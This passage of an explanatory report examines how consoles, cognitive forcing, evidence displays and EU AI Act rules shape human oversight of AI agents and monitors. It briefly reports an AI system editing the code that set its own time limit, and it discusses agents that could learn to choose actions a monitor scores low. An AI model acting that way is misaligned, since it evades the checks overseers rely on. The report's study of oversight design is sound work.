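| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only the display with search results and quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict scored 69.8% overall, which implies they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided people.

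The index of discernment from the first section is about 0.85 for unaided people, 0.95 with the quotations, reasoning and verdict, and 1.18 with the quotations alone. The fuller display mostly made people agree with the AI more often, while the quotations alone made them better at telling when it was right.

However, people shown only the quotations missed some right answers that the fuller display would have given them. If the rates above held everywhere, the fuller display would produce higher accuracy once the AI was right in more than about 74% of cases. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from unusually hard sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat the quotations at higher confidence. A console designer who cares mainly about final accuracy might therefore show the verdict on easy cases, while one who cares more about catching the AI's errors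 has a reason to omit it even then.

The evidence for the quotations is also weaker than it looks in the table. The gain in overall accuracy had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest evidence when nine groups are compared with the same baseline. The quotations did not significantly outperform most of the other displays.

### What changed as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues ran the quotations display again to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%. But the rerun was open to people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3% without help came from the first round, so practice may account for part of the difference.

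Results from a later round make this more likely. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The combined system reached 90.3% when raters had no AI help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, so the benefit of quotations had almost vanished. On the 280 hard sentences, practised people were right 74.1% of the time unaided but only 70.0% with the fullest display, a significant drop.

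Operators who see similar alerts every day are probably more like the practised raters than the new ones. Those results support leaving out the AI's verdict and confidence more strongly than they support adding AI-selected evidence.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus helped unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. This differs from the maze experiments, where higher pay reduced overreliance. Perhaps a bonus for passing a threshold gives people little reason to check any particular sentence, whereas the maze players earned money for each right answer. Raters may also have found the AI's reasoning convincing and seen nothing left to check.

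### Convincing explanations and evidence that people open

Si, Goyal and colleagues had raised that second possibility in their 2023 fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, showing people retrieved passages avoided overreliance. Contrastive explanations, which give the case for and against a claim, reduced overreliance but made people reject more good advice. The opposing outputs in the DeepMind experiment were similarly unhelpful, though the model had not been trained to argue both sides and people had twice as much to read as in the next longest display. Together with Le and colleagues' better results, this suggests that a for-and-against layout can work, but only if people can absorb the information.

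A more recent experiment is more favourable to explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims each, with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no added explanation. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and neither type of explanation made a significant difference.

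Explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations often gave people enough information to decide. Reading only the explanation saves time when it reports the evidence fairly, and these explanations quoted the documents directly. But when an explanation is misleading, fewer people could see the text that would expose it.

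Across all groups, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, between 10% and 28% of people followed links to outside pages. The experiments differed in several ways, but putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped, and console designers can easily do the same.

Because every participant saw the AI's verdict, the experiment can't show what happens without one. The correlation between trust and agreement in the first section comes from the same experiment, so the two results are not independent.

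### Selection, time and missing sources

An AI that gives no verdict still influences readers, because it chooses what to quote. One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, came from a meme that had cut down a longer passage. According to the original passage, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. An evidence-only display that quoted just the part about the badly placed windmill would mislead people without stating any conclusion.

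The DeepMind results suggest that designers can't just show people unselected evidence. Raw search results neither misled raters nor helped them. Raters benefited when the AI picked out the useful passages, but a bad choice at that step could steer people. On average the selected quotations did no clear harm when the AI's verdict was wrong, though this AI had learned to look for both supporting and contradicting sources. A monitor that stops searching once it finds something suspicious might do worse. Compulsory fields, as in the layered console, would reduce the risk, and so would letting the operator run her own search.

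Time is a harder problem. Raters in the ten-group experiment completed about 14 sentences an hour, or a little over four minutes each, and every form of AI help made them slower than the unaided group. At that rate, the operator with forty alerts and ten minutes would need nearly three hours. Evidence without a verdict is therefore practical only for a small share of alerts. Choosing those alerts by the monitor's confidence brings back the blind spot described above. They could instead be chosen by how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can reverse it, which doesn't require the monitor to be less confident when it is wrong.

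Some alerts can't be checked against an outside source. Fok and Weld describe tasks ranging from those where a check settles the answer to those where no check is possible because the outcome depends on facts that neither the person nor the AI can observe. A warning that an agent "appears to be gathering more access than it needs" is near the uncheckable end of that range. The console can list the permissions the agent has requested, but how much access the agent needs is partly a matter of opinion. Showing only the evidence still avoids pushing the operator towards the monitor's view, but it can't make her own view more accurate if the records don't contain the answer.

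### From checking a sentence to judging an action

None of these experiments involved approving or stopping an agent. Their results apply best to the factual questions in an alert, such as whether the address belongs to the auditors, what the second tab contains and whether anyone asked for the file. A quoted record could answer each of these, just as a web page can answer where Einstein was born.

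Deciding whether to send the email also takes judgement. A sentence about fertiliser is true or false whoever reads it, but sending salary data to an auditor may be acceptable in one firm and a breach in another. The operator has to know the firm's rules, guess what the agent's user wanted and estimate what could go wrong. Psychologists whom Fok and Weld cite similarly distinguish problems whose answer one person can demonstrate to another from matters of judgement, which have no demonstrable answer. Evidence should help most with the parts of the operator's task that have demonstrable answers. The judgement may depend more on who the operator is and whom she can ask.

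The raters checked Gemini's sentences against web pages that Gemini had not written, whereas some of the evidence about an agent is its own account of what it was doing. Even a genuine record of the agent's correspondence can mislead. If an attacker has sent the agent a forged request for the prices, the display will include the forgery as evidence that someone asked for them. The most useful quotations for a console therefore come from records that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to, such as the firm's supplier register or its list of approved recipients.

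## The case for making operators judge before they see the AI's answer

Supporters of cognitive forcing think the main weakness of oversight consoles is that people stop examining a case once they have an answer, even one from a machine. An operator can have the firm's supplier register on her screen and still not look at it. Supporters would keep the AI's advice but make the operator think before she can use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick judgement.

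### How a first answer steers the search

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose the console shows the held email with the rating "High" and the reason "confidential supplier prices". The operator confirms that the prices are confidential and that the address is outside the company, so she presses Block. She doesn't look up who owns the address, because the AI's answer gave her no reason to. If she had opened the same records without a rating, she would probably have started by checking who the recipient was.

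Seeing a wrong answer first can strongly sway even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have done better by recording their own rating before seeing the suggestion.

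Operators may also rely more on the AI the longer they use it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people relied more on AI over time when it gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

### Forms of friction

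A console could slow the operator down in several ways:

| Form | What happens with the held email |
|---|---|
| Own judgement first | The console shows the email, the recipient and the spreadsheet, but no rating. The operator chooses Allow or Block, then sees the monitor's view and can change her mind. |
| Delayed advice | She has the same records for 30 seconds before the rating appears. |
| Advice on request | The rating stays hidden until she clicks to see it. |
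| Reason before approval | She sees the rating at once, but the Allow button works only after she has written why this recipient should have this file. |
| Planted test case | On another day, the queue includes an invented email with a wrong recommendation. After she decides, the console tells her it was a test and shows what she missed. |

Recording the operator's judgement first also gives the firm the initial answer that the usual reliance measures need, so it can see how often the monitor's answer leads her to change a right decision. A 30-second delay provides no such record, and she may spend it checking her phone. Asking for a reason only before Allow makes Block easier to choose, even when blocking is wrong, as it is when the recipient is the auditor.

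If the queue contains only actions that the monitor flagged, the operator knows that each one was flagged as suspicious even when the console hides the rating. She can judge independently only if the console mixes in some actions that the monitor passed.

Planted cases encourage attention and also measure it, because the firm knows the right answer to each one. A precise estimate takes many cases, though. An operator who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

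Planting errors also means she should expect more of the alerts in her queue to be wrong. If a monitor is wrong once in 100 alerts and the firm adds four planted errors, the chance that any one alert is wrong rises from 1% to nearly 5% (5 in 104). In the simplified model from the previous section, the effort worth putting into a check rises by the same factor. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones and gains as much from catching either.

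### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these forms on 199 online workers. Each question showed a photograph of a meal and asked the worker to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

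Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of them also saw its confidence when it was unsure. In the cognitive forcing designs, people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Most of the results below are for the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
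|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people answered about 72% of the other questions correctly when they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a 30-second wait.

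When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This finding is based on correlations between people's ratings and their performance. The average ratings differed much less between designs. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with the forcing designs, and the difference was not significant. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

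The benefit may also have depended on Need for Cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers (both the ingredient to remove and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups gained significantly and by similar amounts on the easier task of choosing the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group). The evidence for an uneven benefit is therefore weaker than the paper's summary implies. People high in the trait also trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the other group trusted both equally.

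### Tests with language models

In one trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better than doctors who saw it first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The final difference of three points was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

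The trial fairly tests whether answering first improves results with a strong AI, but it is a poor way to learn whether answering first helps people catch the AI's errors. The AI alone scored well above the unaided doctors, so they usually gained by following it, and the scores don't show how many of its mistakes they caught.

Transcripts from the same trial also showed a problem with giving the AI the doctor's answers first. Doctors pasted their answers in with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A console that passes the operator's first judgement to the monitor may therefore just return her own opinion to her, so the monitor should finish its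 assessment before it receives hers.

Two experiments from 2026 tested questions that people had to answer when they could already see the AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. After rating the output, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, and a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just pressed "Proceed".

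People who looked for assumptions overrelied significantly less than those who answered the what-if question, though participants found the what-if question more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the paper's headline that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than the comparison supports.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the headline result, giving the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of an accurate judgement. But it also makes the tasks with errors look easier, whereas the raw figures make them look harder. This could be because the researchers coded the outcome backwards in one of the analyses, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions exercise. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment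 is weak evidence either way.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against chatbots that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and brand bias on 150 participants. Those without any help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A dismissible warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers suggest that writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. For a console, a short, well-timed warning may be worth trying before a compulsory text box.

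People who rely less on AI seem to form their own view first without being told to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who overrelied least took care to understand the task, while the most overreliant often skipped that stage and copied whole paragraphs. Careful people may be good at both understanding the task and avoiding overreliance, so the pattern doesn't show that making careless people answer first would reduce their overreliance.

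The newer experiments have not reproduced the 2021 result with language-model advice. They haven't refuted it either, because only the medical trial made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the AI in that trial was usually right.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Participants in the 2021 experiment took 15 minutes on average, and the medical and writing studies lasted about an hour, but an operator may spend months at a console. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on.

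This argument extends the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the task, yet she still has to take over when it fails. An operator who mostly approves an agent's work has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and she gradually loses track of what the agent is doing.

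The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions. If a tired operator approves a confident, easily skimmed summary and the developer counts that approval as success, training may produce more summaries like it. The operator would then give her next decision even less attention. The paper presents this as a risk and does not claim that anyone has observed it in a deployed agent.

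It divides the remedies between two groups:

- Developers should have operators record a view before they see the agent's recommendation, let them choose when to see it, and ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. The agent should stop for explicit verification before consequential actions. The console can also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same.
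- Deployers should schedule breaks and rotations, have operators regularly do the underlying work without AI, and reward careful review over volume. Nobody should oversee an agent whose output they benefit from approving. If an operator misses planted errors, the deployer can respond with a break, a rotation or retraining.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Buçinca and colleagues tested recorded first answers, delays and advice on request, and the two 2026 experiments tested questions similar to the paper's. The paper cites earlier research for most of its other proposals but presents some as new, including a check on whether operators still ask for more information when the stakes rise. It does not show that the full set of proposals works for people who oversee agents.

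The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is sound, but it shows only that adapting is harder. We would need evidence on loss of skill to know whether people will fail to adapt.

### Objections to friction

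The obvious drawback is the time it takes. A 30-second delay on each of forty alerts adds up to 20 minutes, and the operator has ten. Supporters answer that only a few alerts should have a delay. Delaying two of the forty would take one minute.

Irritation matters because people who dislike a console may avoid it or look for ways around it. Even if an employer requires them to use it, it can't force them to type a thoughtful answer in a text box. Participants' preference for the what-if question also suggests that how much people like a design is a poor guide to how well it works.

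Operators can also come to treat friction as routine. After a hundred requests for a reason, an operator may paste in "known supplier" without looking. Changing the questions might delay this. Planted cases would reveal it, but operators may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that records of how people review are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse them to judge performance.

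Forcing's most serious drawback for accuracy is that operators reject more good advice. In the 2021 figures, forcing raised the share of right answers by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If the same rates held for a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the operator would catch 19 more errors and overturn 45 more right recommendations per 1,000 alerts. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if an AI error that gets through does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as overturning a right recommendation. That is probably true of leaking salaries but not of misfiling an internal memo. These rates come from a food-choice task, so a firm would need to measure its own.

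Miller criticises cognitive forcing for a different reason. It delays the recommendation, but the accompanying explanation still supports only the machine's choice. Combining a recorded first judgement with evidence for and against several options would address this, but operators would have more to read.

### Choosing when to slow people down

Buçinca and colleagues proposed using the most effective forms of friction only in the small share of cases where they would improve the final decision. They suggested predicting those cases partly from the AI's uncertainty and partly from the person's Need for Cognition, but did not test the idea.

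Uncertainty is useful as one trigger among several. If the AI's own risk score is the only trigger, the console will let the monitor's confident mistakes through unchecked, as happened when Google DeepMind's fact-checking system sent people only the low-confidence sentences. For example, if the monitor recognises the auditors' address, misses the tab with staff salaries and rates the email "Low", the operator gets no pause or question on the version of this email where they are most needed.

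A score-based trigger also reveals the verdict that the interface is meant to hide. Operators will soon learn that a pause means a high suspicion score and no pause means a low one, so they will know the monitor's verdict before they judge the action themselves. An agent that could predict which actions score low could also choose those actions, whether because an attacker had steered it or because training had rewarded it for avoiding scrutiny.

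Rules based on facts in the log are harder to fool. A firm could require operators to record a judgement before any irreversible action, any message to a new outside recipient and any payment above a set amount. It could also require one whenever the monitor lacks a record it needs, such as the list of approved recipients, whatever the risk score. The firm could use the risk score to add cases to this set but never to remove them.

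The firm should also require the same pause for a random sample of the remaining decisions. A 5% sample would cover only one in twenty of the confident errors that the rules miss, so it offers little direct protection. The firm would mainly use the sample to learn what kinds of error its rules miss, which requires someone to establish later which of the sampled decisions were right.

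## The case for not resting safety on individual approvals

Layered displays, quoted evidence and pauses are ways to improve one person's decision about one alert. Critics of individual approvals doubt that safety should depend on that decision, however well the screen is designed. This section starts with the European Union's AI Act because it makes human oversight a legal duty and lists what the overseer must be able to do.

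### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It would probably not cover the agent preparing a bid, but it would cover a system that ranks job applicants, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as at 27 July 2026. The system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer that uses the system, or both.

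The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column gives invented examples for a console that ranks job applicants.

| Point | What the operator must be able to do | How the console might help |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | List the kinds of job the provider tested, and show when shortlisting rates shift |
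| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Report how many planted errors she has missed |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explain that a score of 80 is a rank, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Let her shortlist an applicant whom the AI ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the run and hold any rejection emails that have not gone out |

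A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Point (b) requires that operators be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is easier to achieve than getting them to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on every screen, but it can't stop a deployer from giving the reviewer 15 seconds per applicant.

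Article 16(a), as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk as the Act defines it. Article 26 doesn't limit how many cases one person may review in a day.

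### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the application of Article 14 without changing its wording. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Annex III date was previously 2 August 2026. The deployer's duties move to the same two new dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

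Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It adds that a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives their deadline as August 2030.

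There is still little official guidance on Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. Guidance on meeting the requirements will follow. Under the draft, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a company can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding someone to approve the output.

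The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ* page. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German listing for the draft, gives a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a comment deadline of 7 October. If the EU adopts the final version as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard's treatment of "effectively overseen" could therefore matter more in practice than the Act's wording.

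### Objections to relying on a sign-off

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people often can't do the supervising that rules of this kind assign to them. He also argues that the rules make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to be checking. Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises his proposal, the institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and the plan would need democratic review and approval. This shifts the burden of proof from the operator, who has to find faults in a running system, to the institution that wants to run it.

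The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the person nearest to it, even though she had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose the operator with forty alerts allows the email with the hidden salaries tab. The log shows her name and the time of her click, but probably not who built a monitor that reads only the first tab, or who decided that one person could clear forty alerts in ten minutes.

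### Evidence from a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh applied the idea to AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026). They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing, and have enough control to change it. Builders tend to provide a way to intervene but neglect the other two conditions, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

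Their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the output check. Anyone asked to approve the result would have had good reason to do so. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

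Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices and find limits in each:

- **Post-hoc auditing** reviews the output and the record after the agent has finished. The record can be very long. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent while it works. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, showed how a plot of a fly's left and right front legs can help. The two lines should alternate when the fly walks, so he can see at a glance if they don't. The plot can still look plausible when every label is one video frame out, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.
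- **Steering** sets limits and instructions before the agent starts. The team debated how much of the method to include in the prompt. With too little, the agent has to guess, and with too much, the scientists have already done the work they want to test.

The report recommends that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, provide clear controls for steering, and choose what to display according to the task and the user. It recommends that deployers arrange access to logs and independent review before they adopt an agent. They should also specify who can halt it, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, give those people time to do so, and organise review by teams and by the whole institution. A better console could meet most of the recommendations for builders but very few of those for deployers.

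The fieldwork shows that an acceptable answer can hide an invalid method. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the recommendations would reduce failures. The fieldwork used benchmark tasks, and experts could examine each run at leisure afterward. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the two works aren't independent support for the same conclusion.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

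The European Commission's research service tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay.

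The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. Two "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left those inputs out, and its measured accuracy was lower (84.5%, against about 91% to 92%).

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

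Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from algorithms, rather than automation bias.

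The advice still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. An earlier summary, the European Commission's *Fair decision-making* (2024), said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That is a reasonable description of individual choices, but it omits the change in the overall pattern.

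The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Its figures support a weaker claim, because those preferences influenced choices about as much without AI as with either version of the AI.

The result is evidence against expecting a warning and an override button to remove discrimination. But the study had no comparison group that used the generic AI without a warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped a little. The pay is a bigger limitation, because it rewarded choosing high performers, not correcting unfair advice. Nobody was specifically assigned to look for discrimination, either. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that the same conflict arises at work.

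Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time. Choosing a man over a woman may be reasonable in a single case, and the bias appears only across many choices.

### Alternatives to approving each action

An approval prompt is one of several ways to reduce harm, as a simple formula shows:

expected harm = *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *h*

Here *n* is the number of actions the agent takes, *e* is the share that would do harm, *d* is the share of those that someone stops in time, and *h* is the average harm from each one that gets through. Approval changes only *d*. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails, ten of them harmful, and the operator stops six, so four get through. If the firm restricts the agent to addresses in its supplier register, and this prevents half the harmful emails, five remain, and two get through at the same 60% catch rate. To achieve that through attention alone, the operator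 would have to catch eight of the ten.

**Limits on the agent** include restricted folders, spending caps and lists of permitted recipients. The agent must not be able to change them. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", the system tried to edit the code that set its time limit instead of making its experiment run faster. A limit written only in the agent's instructions, or in a file it can edit, offers little protection.

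**Reversible actions** reduce *h*. The firm can hold outgoing email for an hour, archive files instead of deleting them and prepare payments as drafts. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and once a recipient has read the salaries, the disclosure can't be reversed. Still, making most actions reversible gives the operator more time for the few that aren't.

**Automated review** uses a second model or a set of rules to check every action, and researchers have begun to compare it with human approval and standing rules in experiments. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but it may miss the same harmful actions as the monitor. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer misses 20%, both miss only 2% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses. A reviewer that checks a different record, such as the supplier register,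 is therefore probably more useful than a second model reading the same trace.

**Sampling and later audit** can reveal patterns. If a fault affects 1% of actions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. Someone still has to recognise the fault, which in the fly case meant checking the method as well as the answer. Audits are particularly good for detecting discrimination, because an auditor can compare outcomes for men and women with similar qualifications. Gaube and colleagues likewise suggest monitoring fairness between groups across many decisions. But an audit comes too late for people the firm has already rejected, unless the firm reopens their cases.

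**Proof before deployment** would require evidence that the human overseer catches errors. Walter (2023) proposed that the AI Act require tests of whether human oversight is feasible and effective, and that nobody rely on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Experience on the job may not replace such tests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when they were given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

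A firm might require operators to catch at least 80% of harmful actions, though Article 14 sets no such figure. To allow for chance, it would want them to catch about 88 of 100 planted in a test. A pass would be provisional, and the firm would need to repeat the test, because testers can plant only the harmful actions they think of, and operators are probably more alert during a trial than a year later.

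### What people are still for

Defenders of human oversight reply that none of these measures can replace a person's judgement. *Better together* identifies three reasons in the literature to expect oversight to make AI fairer: people can correct errors and bias, be held accountable when an AI system has no legal liability, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article finds that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

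The last reason involves the work that is hardest to automate. A rule can apply a settled policy on career gaps to every applicant, but someone has to decide whether the policy is fair, and reasonable people will disagree. Rules also fail in cases nobody foresaw. If the auditors merge with another firm and change their address, the supplier register will block a legitimate email until a person checks it. Human correction does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine's article cites UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

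Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they added value by judging each applicant's particular situation, but that discretion also means reviewers can act on their own prejudices. Accountability is also a weaker reason for individual approvals than it seems. Naming a person gives the injured party someone to blame, but it makes the system safer only if that person had the authority and time to prevent the harm.

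Passi and Singh agree that agents will always need human oversight, so the disagreement is mostly about which decisions people should make. A manager who decides which addresses an agent may write to exercises judgement as much as an operator who approves each email, and she can spend a morning on the decision. Individual approval still makes sense for rare, irreversible actions that depend on context. But when a firm estimates its remaining risk, it should rely only on the catch rate it has measured for the approval step.

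The interface can show the operator what the agent has permission to do, how long she has to undo an action and who else can decide, and it can show an auditor the pattern across many cases. It can't give the operator more time or the authority to overrule her manager, or settle whether the firm should use the agent at all. But it can record how long her queue was and exactly what was on her screen when she decided. If the salaries go out, the firm can then see that the preview left out the second tab, and fix the preview.

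## Do AI-written explanations help people catch wrong advice?

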